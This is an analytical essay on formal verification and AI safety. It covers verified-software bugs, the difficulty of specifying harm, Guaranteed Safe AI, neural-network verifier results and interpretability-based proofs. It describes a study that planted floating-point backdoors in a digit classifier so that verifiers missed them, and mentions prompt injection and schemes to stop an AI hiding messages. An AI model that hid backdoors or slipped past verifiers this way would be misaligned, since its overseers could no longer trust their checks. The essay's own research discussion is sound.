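Bugs in the shim layer usually came from assumptions that did not hold in practice. Verdi's code erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar assumed a reliable network but sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. The worst tool bug was in IronFleet's build program. If the underlying solver crashed, it could report that any program had passed verification, even one that asserted something false.

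On a strict count, specifications account for only 2 of the 16 bugs. But Fonseca and colleagues define a specification to include its assumptions about the environment, and they trace all 11 shim bugs to a mismatch between the assumptions behind the proved code and the shim's actual behavior. By that definition, 13 of the 16 bugs involve the specification. Most of them were in small pieces of code, typically a few hundred lines, that a team could test thoroughly.

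The absence of protocol bugs is strong evidence for the value of the proofs. Fonseca and colleagues also read a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in everyday use and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because those systems are larger and have far more users. Their explanation is that a specification works as a second, separate description of the program. A proved component can fail at something the proof covers only if the code is wrong and the specification or the tools are also wrong in a way that hides the error. A specification therefore gives less protection if its author copied it from the code, since the same mistake may then appear in both.

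Fonseca and colleagues also suggest testing a specification by damaging the program on purpose and running the proof again. They built a tool that disables randomly chosen pieces of code. If the proof still succeeds, the specification probably does not require what the disabled code did. With some guidance about where to look, the tool rediscovered IronFleet's missing requirement.

### What existed before the proofs

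In most of these cases, the specification, or the agreement behind it, existed before anyone started on the proof. IEEE 754 was about ten years old when AMD's divider was verified against it, and the cryptographic algorithms in HACL* already had published definitions. The rules of C were older than Astrée. RATP had to decide what it wanted from a driverless line whether or not anyone used B. Amazon's team had no written specification, but it could reconstruct one from a working engine. seL4 fits least well, because its developers worked out the design and the specification together, but they were building on earlier kernels in the L4 family and had a running prototype before the main proof.

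To some extent this reflects how teams chose their projects. Everest chose software with published standards because a verified version could then replace an existing one. When the researchers moved on to private components of the Windows kernel, which had no standard, they found that working out the specification could take substantial effort. It helped to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results, much as Amazon did. The lack of a written specification made verification take more work but did not prevent it. But in those cases the team had a working program whose behaviour people already accepted. Every project described here had at least a prior agreement or a working system to compare against.

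## Can the wanted behaviour of an AI system be specified?

Developers of some learned components can also compare them against an existing system, but developers of a general-purpose assistant have no such system. Two requirements that look equally simple in English show how much this difference matters.

### Two short requirements

The first is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. De Moura (2026), in the talk *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in the Lean language and proved this property. For every file d smaller than 2^30 bytes (about a gigabyte) and every compression level k,

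decompress(compress(d, k)) = d.

The formula already contains the right answer, d, so nobody has to define a good decompressed file. Nothing outside the program matters either. The theorem still has a world gap. On its own, it covers only the two functions it names, and a compressor that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a 156-byte archive that crashed the library by declaring a size of several exabytes. The bug was in the code that reads archives, and nobody had proved anything about that code. But these omissions are easy to describe, and an engineer could deal with each by adding another theorem.

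The second requirement is that an assistant never helps anyone do serious harm. If M is the model and c is a conversation up to the user's latest message, we can begin in much the same way:

for every conversation c: not Harmful(c, M(c)).

Everything in this line has an exact meaning except "Harmful". Defining it as a list of forbidden phrases would make a proof possible in principle. But a user can ask for a poison recipe in different words, another language or code, and a list long enough to cover all these requests would also block toxicology textbooks.

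So we might define harm by its effects. The lethal dose of a drug is useful to a nurse and also to a murderer. If both type the same words, c is the same for both, and no definition of Harmful(c, M(c)) can tell them apart. The difference is in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, distinguish specifications about a system's outputs from specifications about the outcomes of those outputs. The second kind needs a world model, a mathematical description of what happens after the system acts. With a world model W, the requirement could become

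P_W(the reply causes serious harm | c) ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest risk that people will accept.

Now W has to predict what people will do with the reply. "Causes" also needs a definition, presumably one that compares the outcome with what would have happened if the assistant had refused. The definition would have to settle whether the assistant causes a murder when the murderer could have found the dose in a library. Dalrymple and colleagues cite theoretical definitions of harm and causation, but consider neither term easy to formalise in general, and note that people disagree about borderline cases of harm. "Never" is difficult too, because someone can split a dangerous project into twenty innocent questions and ask them from different accounts, which a limit on each reply would not catch.

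We could try to avoid defining harm, but the alternatives have their own problems. We could require that the assistant never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then we would need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. We could also train a second network to score replies for harm and require a low score. That is a formal specification, but a proof of it would show only that the second network gives the assistant's replies low scores. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for harm may work well in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimises against it.

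Even with a perfect definition of harm, the specification would also need a clause requiring the assistant to be useful. Without one, an assistant could meet the specification by refusing every request, just as a program could meet a requirement that its output be sorted by always returning an empty list. The clause about usefulness may be as hard to write as the definition of harm.

### Robustness and the ACAS Xu properties

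Researchers have exact specifications for some learned components. The most common is robustness, which requires a network to give the same answer for all nearby inputs. It is common partly because researchers don't have to specify the right answer. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested one network at five inputs, measuring distance by the largest change to any single number in the input. At three inputs, no change of up to 0.1 altered the answer. At the other two, changes of up to 0.05 could alter it, but changes of up to 0.025 could not.

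Robustness is a weak property. A network that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly robust, and robustness at an input does not show that the answer there is correct. A useful network can't be robust everywhere, because the right answer has to change somewhere. Katz and colleagues also define a global version, which allows the scores behind the answer to change only slightly between any two nearby inputs, but they could prove it only for small networks. With language, it is also unclear what "nearby" should mean. Adding one word, such as "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewording the whole sentence may preserve it.

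The ten ACAS Xu properties come closer to describing what a network should do. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its developers originally stored the advisories in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks, totalling less than 3 megabytes, to replace the table. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

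One property concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. With distance in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, it requires that

if 1500 ≤ distance ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ direction ≤ 0.06, relative heading ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980 and intruder's speed ≥ 960, then the advice is not "clear of conflict".

Katz and colleagues searched for inputs that would violate each of the ten. In the table, a lower score means better advice.

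| | Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Held for 41; no answer in time for 4 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Failed for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than one's own aircraft: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held |
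| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Held |
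| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |

People could write these properties because the inputs are a few physical quantities and the networks replaced a table whose behaviour was already known. The table also helped them interpret a failure of property 8, where the tool found an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. Thirty-five networks violated property 2 because they strongly favour repeating their previous advice. After advising a turn, they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The researchers report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, so the fault was in the specification.

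Property 3 leaves out three of the 45 networks. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020), which presents a later checking method, applies the property to two of those three and finds violations in both. These two networks handle cases in which the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for about a minute or longer, so "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice. Their output counts as a fault only if the specification is meant to cover such cases.

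The properties also cover only parts of the input space, and proving them does not show that aircraft following the advice will avoid each other. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with other work to prove that.

Few learned components replace a table that could serve as their specification. *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, 2022) lists several reasons why specifications for the rest are hard to write. Some tasks are hard to define formally; nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, for example. Designers of learning systems usually state their goals as a score to maximise, while formal methods mostly use requirements that are either met or not. Often the only statement of correct behaviour is a finite set of labelled examples, which doesn't define the correct output for other inputs.

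"Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence" mainly recommends specifying the whole system first. We can require a self-driving car to keep a certain distance from every obstacle without defining what an obstacle looks like to a camera. That makes the specification much easier to write, but proving that the car meets it requires a model of the road, the sensors and the other drivers.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

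Dalrymple and colleagues build on this idea. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to provide a quantitative guarantee that their AI system is safe, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. The guarantee has three parts. The world model W describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification S states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then establishes, for an AI system A, that

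P_W(A violates S) ≤ ε.

If ε is zero, this is an ordinary proof. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. While the system runs, a monitor compares events with the world model's predictions and switches control to a simpler backup if they don't match.

Where people's behaviour is too complicated to forecast, the world model can allow a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for each one. But errors in the model add up. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, and a proof covering n steps justifies a confidence of at least (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001, that is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. This is one reason to deploy a system for a short time and then verify it again.

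They also rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide. Rules in ordinary language that another AI interprets are at level 2, and hand-written formal specifications of limited properties are at level 3. Level 7 is a specification of everything that people might want in every context. The ACAS Xu properties would fit level 3, while "never helps anyone do serious harm" belongs several levels higher.

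Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Even a superintelligent system, they argue, cannot prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. People can therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and its proof, as long as they control the specification and the proof checker. Under this proposal, hardware would run only programs that have a valid proof, and ordinary code that reproduces what neural networks have learned would mostly replace them.

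They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. The theorem states that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it.

This argument is good for a computer that the axioms describe completely, but weaker for anything else. If the axioms leave out a fact about the world, a property may lack a proof even though nothing could ever violate it. The opposite error, in which a proven property fails because an attacker uses something the axioms omit, is more dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want to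 extend proofs to hardware for this reason, but then someone has to write the axioms for the hardware.

They postpone requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with easier ones, such as preventing anyone without valid credentials from accessing a computer.

### Do proofs tell us about the world?

Two philosophers raised the main objection decades earlier. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a proof relates a program to a specification, and that both depend on a model of the world that the proof does not test. His examples include a 1960 false alarm in which an American early-warning system reported the rising moon as a Soviet missile attack. In *Program Verification* (1988), James Fetzer argued that we can prove things about an algorithm, which is abstract, but that a running program is a physical process, and we can predict its behaviour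 only from experience.

Both points apply to every system in the industrial record. The seL4 proofs leave out the processor's caches, and CompCert produced impossible instructions because its definition of the processor was incomplete. But CompCert's proved parts were far more reliable than the same parts of other compilers. So proofs aren't useless for AI merely because they concern models. The model's accuracy matters more, and processors are easier to model accurately than the human body or public opinion, because manufacturers build them to match a written description.

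The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), raises a version of the objection. He says a safety proof based on today's physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer, that current theories are already accurate in the conditions where today's AI systems operate. But they acknowledge that we cannot determine from the laws of physics alone whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells.

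Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but nobody proved that it would land safely. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such a guarantee would need both a formal model of the physical process and detailed data about its starting conditions. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues that the three-part proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather that person spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

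Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but says that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, we can model a temperature as staying below 50 degrees without knowing its exact value or the complete starting conditions. A model that covers everything that can really happen, and more, is called a sound overapproximation, and anything we prove safe in it is also safe in reality. Ammann adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit.

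In a comment under Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to think that such models could be both sound and informative enough to be useful. A model that allows for everything is sound, but no interesting property holds in it. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That seems unfair, because a guarantee that depends on a model is a good reason to check whether the model still holds. Hatfield-Dodds's more general complaint was that advocates refer to well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but to the dangers of advanced AI when they discuss importance. This is harder to answer. Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter answered in early 2025 that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA, a British research funding agency, was paying for projects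 that would test it. The two sides agree about the logic but disagree about how much of the world people can model well enough, and only working examples can settle that.

Dickson wrote that advocates expect failure rates of 0% from AI in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can itself include probabilities of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow this in their definition. The reply works less well for Tegmark and Omohundro, who list proofs of bounds on probability as a research goal but also promise AI that provably cannot do certain harmful things.

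Ammann agrees with the critics about chatbots and does not consider the approach promising for them, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems intractable. Ammann recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well.

### The DNA example

Much of the argument has been about machines that make DNA to order, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. People on the same side of that argument have proposed quite different requirements for these machines.

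| Requirement | Proposed by | What people would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Designs are safe for humans | Tegmark and Omohundro | How any design could affect a human body |
| The risk of harmful use is below a set limit | Dalrymple and colleagues | How molecular structure relates to disease |
| The machine cannot make certain pathogens | Dalrymple and colleagues | Which sequences produce those pathogens |
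| The machine makes only approved sequences | Omohundro, in a comment under Ammann's reply | Which sequences a biosafety board has approved |
| A virus cannot enter human cells | Ammann | How each of its proteins interacts with those on the surface of human cells |

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds criticised the most demanding version. Dickson argued that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. Hatfield-Dodds said the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and pointed out that biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

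Omohundro replied that nobody had proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list L of permitted sequences, and the proof would cover only the machine:

for every sequence s: if the machine makes s, then s is in L.

This is about as short as the theorem about decompression, and a team could probably verify the software part of it with existing methods, though Omohundro also wants protection against physical tampering, which is harder. But it is a smaller claim than the one in the 2023 paper, where Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI would not synthesise biochemical designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". The board is now responsible for the biology, and researchers would have to wait for approval whenever they wanted a new sequence.

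Ammann keeps more of the original ambition. Ammann argues that we can guarantee a virus will not infect people without predicting the course of a disease, by checking every protein the virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair would let the virus in. The test would reject some harmless sequences, including useful gene therapies. It bounds a harm without describing good behaviour, and is clearly easier than simulating a body. But Ammann concedes that building a full defence system around the test is beyond current capabilities. The test also covers only infection, while Dalrymple and colleagues' requirement includes toxic chemicals.

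So the objection applies to "safe for humans" but not to a list of approved sequences. Ammann's version is between the two, and whether the objection applies to it depends on whether biologists can predict protein interactions reliably enough to rule out every dangerous pair.

### Limiting what an AI can do

Omohundro replies more generally that engineers don't have to model the world as they find it. Chip designers follow rules that make their circuits predictable, and the builders of AI systems could likewise put a checker between a complicated model and anything it can affect. The seL4 and Amazon teams similarly designed software to suit the proof.

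Ammann proposes a strict version of this for AI systems clever enough to manipulate people. The AI may answer only when it can prove that its answer is the only correct one. It can then either give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit and leaves almost no room for a hidden message. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would fit this restriction. Ammann's essay gives no figure, and the fraction may be small, since most requests to an assistant have many acceptable answers.

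AI could also help people write specifications. Dickson expects it to help more with proofs than with modelling, the harder part. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to find cases where two candidate specifications differ, and Ammann suggests using it to look for surprising consequences of a draft. This seems realistic, since a much simpler tool rediscovered the missing requirement in IronFleet by disabling pieces of the program. But when two specifications differ on whether an assistant should answer a question, a person still has to decide which is right.

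Recent proposals for AI agents, which act by using other software, mostly specify the actions and leave the model alone. An article in ACM Queue proposes that an agent must produce a formal proof that its planned actions are safe before it may carry them out. Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, argues for the same principle and would use an SMT solver in the checking. Both are responding partly to prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. A rule for an office agent might be that

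for every message m in the plan: if m contains customer records, then the recipient of m is an employee.

The checker needs a list of employees and a reliable way to track where data came from, and the company can build its software to provide both. It doesn't have to determine why the agent is sending the message or whether someone has tricked the agent. The rule is much closer to the specifications in the industrial record than to a definition of harm. It could stop an agent from sending customer records to a stranger, but it would allow a message giving a colleague dangerously wrong medical advice.

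## Can a trained neural network itself be verified?

A rule about an office agent's messages doesn't constrain the model itself. To prove something about the model, we have to reason about its weights, because nearly everything we might want to prove depends on them. The trusted core of a language model is small in lines of code, since a programmer can write the software that runs a transformer in a few hundred lines, compared with 8,700 for seL4. But that software is the same whether the weights produce medical advice or chess commentary.

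### Why proofs work on ordinary code

The induction in the insertion-sort proof worked because the programmer wrote the insertion step to preserve the order. The proof relies on the same fact that makes the program work. Much larger programs can have this structure, as the Sizewell B reactor software did.

A verifier can work through a network one layer at a time in a similar way. But nobody designed the units in a layer to do particular jobs, so nobody can specify what the 4,017th unit of the ninth layer should output. With no intermediate specifications to prove, the verifier has to calculate facts about each layer from the weights. These are usually bounds on what each unit can output, and researchers call the method bound propagation.

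### A network with two units

Many networks are built from a simple operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with one input x and two units that both compute ReLU(x). The output is the first unit minus the second:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

The true answer is always 0. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 0.6.

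The simplest method tracks an interval for each unit. Both units output something between 0 and 1, so y is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to be useful, since 1 is more than 0.6. The method does not account for both units receiving the same x, so it includes the impossible case in which one outputs 1 and the other 0. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls such errors "stupid mistakes" but adds that methods of this kind work well in practice.

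Better tools keep formulas in x instead of plain numbers. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2 and never below the line x/2. Using the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2.

The x terms cancel, which proves that y stays below 0.6. We still can't prove that y stays below 0.1 this way, so we have to split the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, both units output x, and y = x − x = 0. If x is negative, both output 0, and y is 0 again. Within each case the network does only linear arithmetic, so the answer is exact.

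Checking every case can be impractical because each unit can be on or off, so n units can give up to 2^n combinations. An ACAS Xu network has only 300 units, but 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. Usually far fewer combinations can occur (in our example the two units always switch together, which leaves two cases out of four). The leading tools therefore compute bounds first and split the problem only when the bounds are too loose to settle the question. They either consider a unit's on and off states separately or divide a range of inputs in two, then repeat the process on each part.

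*Reluplex*, the solver that Katz and colleagues built for ACAS Xu, delays splitting into cases in another way. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output values to be inconsistent, fixes the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits only where it has to.

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete, so no such trick is likely to work every time. NP-completeness means that a violation is easy to confirm once we know which units are on, because only linear inequalities remain. It also means that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a puzzle that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. We can turn any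 such puzzle into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, part of the network computes whether the conditions hold, and the rest rules out inputs other than exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and no known algorithm is.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it alone doesn't establish how hard it is to verify the networks that people train. An annual competition for neural-network verifiers includes 100 puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, that its organisers turned into networks in this way. Four tools solved all of them (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

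### What today's verifiers can do

The best available evidence comes from the 2026 competition. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and 13 tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months by having an AI write the code.

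The table gives the winner's results on seven of the 24 problem sets.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone stays stable within a region | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same class for a range of rewordings | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power-grid predictor | 4,000–680,000 | Predictions break physical limits only slightly | 62 | 6 | 1 |
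| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign reader | 905,000–1.7 million | Robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Robustness | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Robustness, from one changed pixel to all | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These are real achievements, and the largest network is about ten thousand times the size of an ACAS Xu network. But the participants voted on which problems went into the main track, the proposers chose problems that fit a time limit, and the teams could tune their tools, so 94% is not the share of all networks that people can verify.

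Language models are also much bigger and harder to verify. Kimi K2, an openly available language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. Transformers are harder to bound than older networks because they multiply together quantities that all depend on the input, and use several kinds of nonlinear operation besides ReLU. To make the problem manageable, the competition's vision transformers were cut to two or three layers, with one standard component replaced by a simpler one. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The winner could prove for 61.5% of the images that the label stays the same when every colour value changes by at most 1/255.

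Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This may be a breakthrough, but we can't tell from this problem set, because its proposers had removed nearly all the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would get the same score. The organisers also counted ten of ACT's answers elsewhere in the competition as wrong or unsupported, along with 94 from another tool, NeuralSAT. A proof assistant has a small kernel that rejects bad proofs, but with neural network verifiers we mostly have to trust the whole program. Ladner and colleagues describe making the tools produce checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

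The sentence classifier comes closest to the concerns people have about chatbots. It has to recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the proposers generated rewordings, had another model turn them into lists of numbers, and drew the smallest box containing those lists. The classifier was supposed to give the same answer everywhere in the box, but in 61% of cases it didn't. Some of the failures may be at points that don't correspond to any sentence, and the proofs don't cover the model that produced the numbers. A box around some rewordings may also miss others. So the world gap we saw with robustness in language remains even for a tiny network.

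Researchers are still working on larger transformers, as in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026). *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead proposes relating types of transformer to simpler machines that theorists already understand well. None of the competition's results suggests that a proof about a frontier model is close.

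### The network on paper and the network on the chip

Most verifiers reason about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. The network that people use rounds after every step. The IEEE 754 standard, which AMD's engineers used for their divider, fixes the result of each single addition, but it doesn't fix the order in which a program adds up a long list. In 32-bit arithmetic,

(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0, but (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1,

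because 2^24 + 1 is not a number that the format can store. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs it handles at once.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added a few units that compute sums like the one above. The result of such a sum depends on the kind of machine running the network, and can switch on a backdoor that makes the network give wrong answers. One of their networks got 98% of digits right when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, and 0.1% when it handled them one at a time.

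The verifiers the researchers tested caught that backdoor, but all ten set-ups missed two others. One switched on when the network ran at a different numerical precision from the verifier, and it worked as designed. The other needed an unusual order of addition that never occurred in the environments the researchers tried. The verifiers' results were correct for the network as defined mathematically.

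Someone planted these backdoors deliberately, and networks without them are less fragile. If a proof shows that the correct answer scores well above the alternatives, small rounding differences can't change the result. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that existing verifiers produce. It also notes that specialised AI chips may use numbers as short as 8 bits, which makes the rounding coarser.

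The problem is solvable in principle. Szász and colleagues show that bounds are reliable if the machine always adds in the same order and the verifier exactly follows that order and the machine's rounding rules. Jia and Rinard's *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) suggests avoiding the issue by using networks that compute with whole numbers. Either way, the company running the model would have to give up some freedom to optimise, and *TAO* (2025) describes the overhead of removing such variation as non-trivial. The arithmetic is a part of the trusted base that ordinary engineering can fix, much like the hardware details missing from the seL4 proofs. I think it is a serious nuisance but not the main obstacle.

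### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

The main obstacle is the network's lack of structure. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a network has learned by studying its weights and internal activity. If researchers could recover the algorithm, they might be able to build a short proof around it, as they do for ordinary code. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea on a very simple task, in which a network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest.

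They trained 151 small transformers on this, each with one layer and about 8,300 weights (roughly one weight for each line of C in seL4). On average the networks were right for 99.92% of inputs. The goal was to prove a lower bound b on this accuracy:

(share of all inputs on which the network is right) ≥ b.

There are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. That counts as a proof, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the list. A proof is "compact" if it needs much less computation than trying every input.

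The researchers found that the networks had learned a sensible method. A transformer gives each item in its input a certain amount of attention, and these gave a number about 3.4 times as much as the number just below it. They then copied whatever they attended to, which was nearly always the largest number. The order of the numbers hardly mattered.

This knowledge makes it possible to avoid checking most inputs. For example, the researchers showed that if a network is right on certain simple lists, with at most three different numbers each, it is also right on the more complicated lists that combine them. To save more work, they replaced tables of weights with simpler approximations and assumed the worst case for whatever the approximations left out.

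| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group similar cases and assume the worst within each group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first step cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Further steps weaken the guarantee much more and reduce the work only modestly. Gross and colleagues found that the guarantee was tighter when the interpretation matched the network more faithfully, which supports the idea that understanding a network shortens proofs about it.

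They also found what weakens the guarantee. The learned algorithm accounts for most of what the network does, and the rest looks like noise. The noise in different parts of the network mostly cancels out, but a proof can't rely on this without a justification, and there may be no short one. The proof therefore has to cover the case where all the small errors push in the worst direction together. In some versions this lowered the guaranteed accuracy from over 60% to 0.0003%.

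Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up, writes the error after layer l as

error(l) ≤ K · error(l − 1) + new error in layer l,

where K is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If K is 2, an error in the first layer can grow about a millionfold over twenty more layers.

The follow-up addresses another weakness of the original work, the need to devise each proof by hand. It uses a crosscoder, a tool that automatically breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features, and shows how to turn the result into a proof. The researchers tried it on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. They got a meaningful bound within some single layers, but the bound for the whole model was vacuous, meaning that it ruled nothing out. They had expected this, and they present the method as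 a roadmap.

Quinn Dougherty, who would rather verify what surrounds the model, considers the 2024 paper close to a negative result. Dougherty thinks it was the last good chance to show that formal verification of neural networks could work in time to matter, and that the proofs would require far too many resources for anything like a current model. Dougherty argues that if even a toy transformer on a toy task needs this much work for a mediocre bound, the approach is not viable.

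I think the conclusion is probably right, but the amount of computation may not be the best argument for it. The shorter proofs need a number of operations that grows roughly with v²k², where v is the number of possible tokens and k is the length of the input. With 100,000 possible tokens and an input of 1,000 tokens, that is 10^16 operations, which a single modern graphics processor could do in minutes. But the formula holds only for one-layer networks that have learned this particular algorithm, so it doesn't apply to a real language model. For a real model, nobody has the explanation that the proof would need or knows how to stop the errors from compounding. More computing power won't solve these problems by itself, because they are about understanding.

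### Networks trained to be easy to verify

If trained networks lack the structure that proofs need, perhaps we should train them differently. In certified training, the training program computes bounds on the network's output for inputs near each example, much like those for the two-unit network, and penalises the network if the bounds allow a wrong answer. The network ends up with weights for which even loose bounds can rule out wrong answers.

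This training works, but it lowers accuracy. The competition includes networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. When colour values may change by up to 2/255, the best of these networks is right on 83.5% of test images and provably both right and robust on 66.0%. At 8/255 the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks get well over 95% of these images right, but without guarantees. The proofs can also remain difficult after this training. On a version of the network with wider layers, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14% of the images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

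A company might accept such a loss of accuracy in a small controller whose failure could kill someone. A developer is very unlikely to accept it in a general-purpose assistant, and the guarantee would still cover only robustness.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

We could also ask for less than certainty. The usual way to estimate how often a network fails is to test it on random inputs. If it fails with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a billion, we would need about three billion tests without a failure. Some tools in the competition offer similar statistical guarantees, and they can handle larger networks than exact methods.

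For very rare failures, it would be better to calculate the probability from the weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simple setting. Its method goes through the network layer by layer, as bound propagation does, but tracks how the values are typically distributed (their averages, how they vary together, and finer details) instead of the worst case. It can therefore account for most errors cancelling, which the compact proofs couldn't do. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as the events became rarer.

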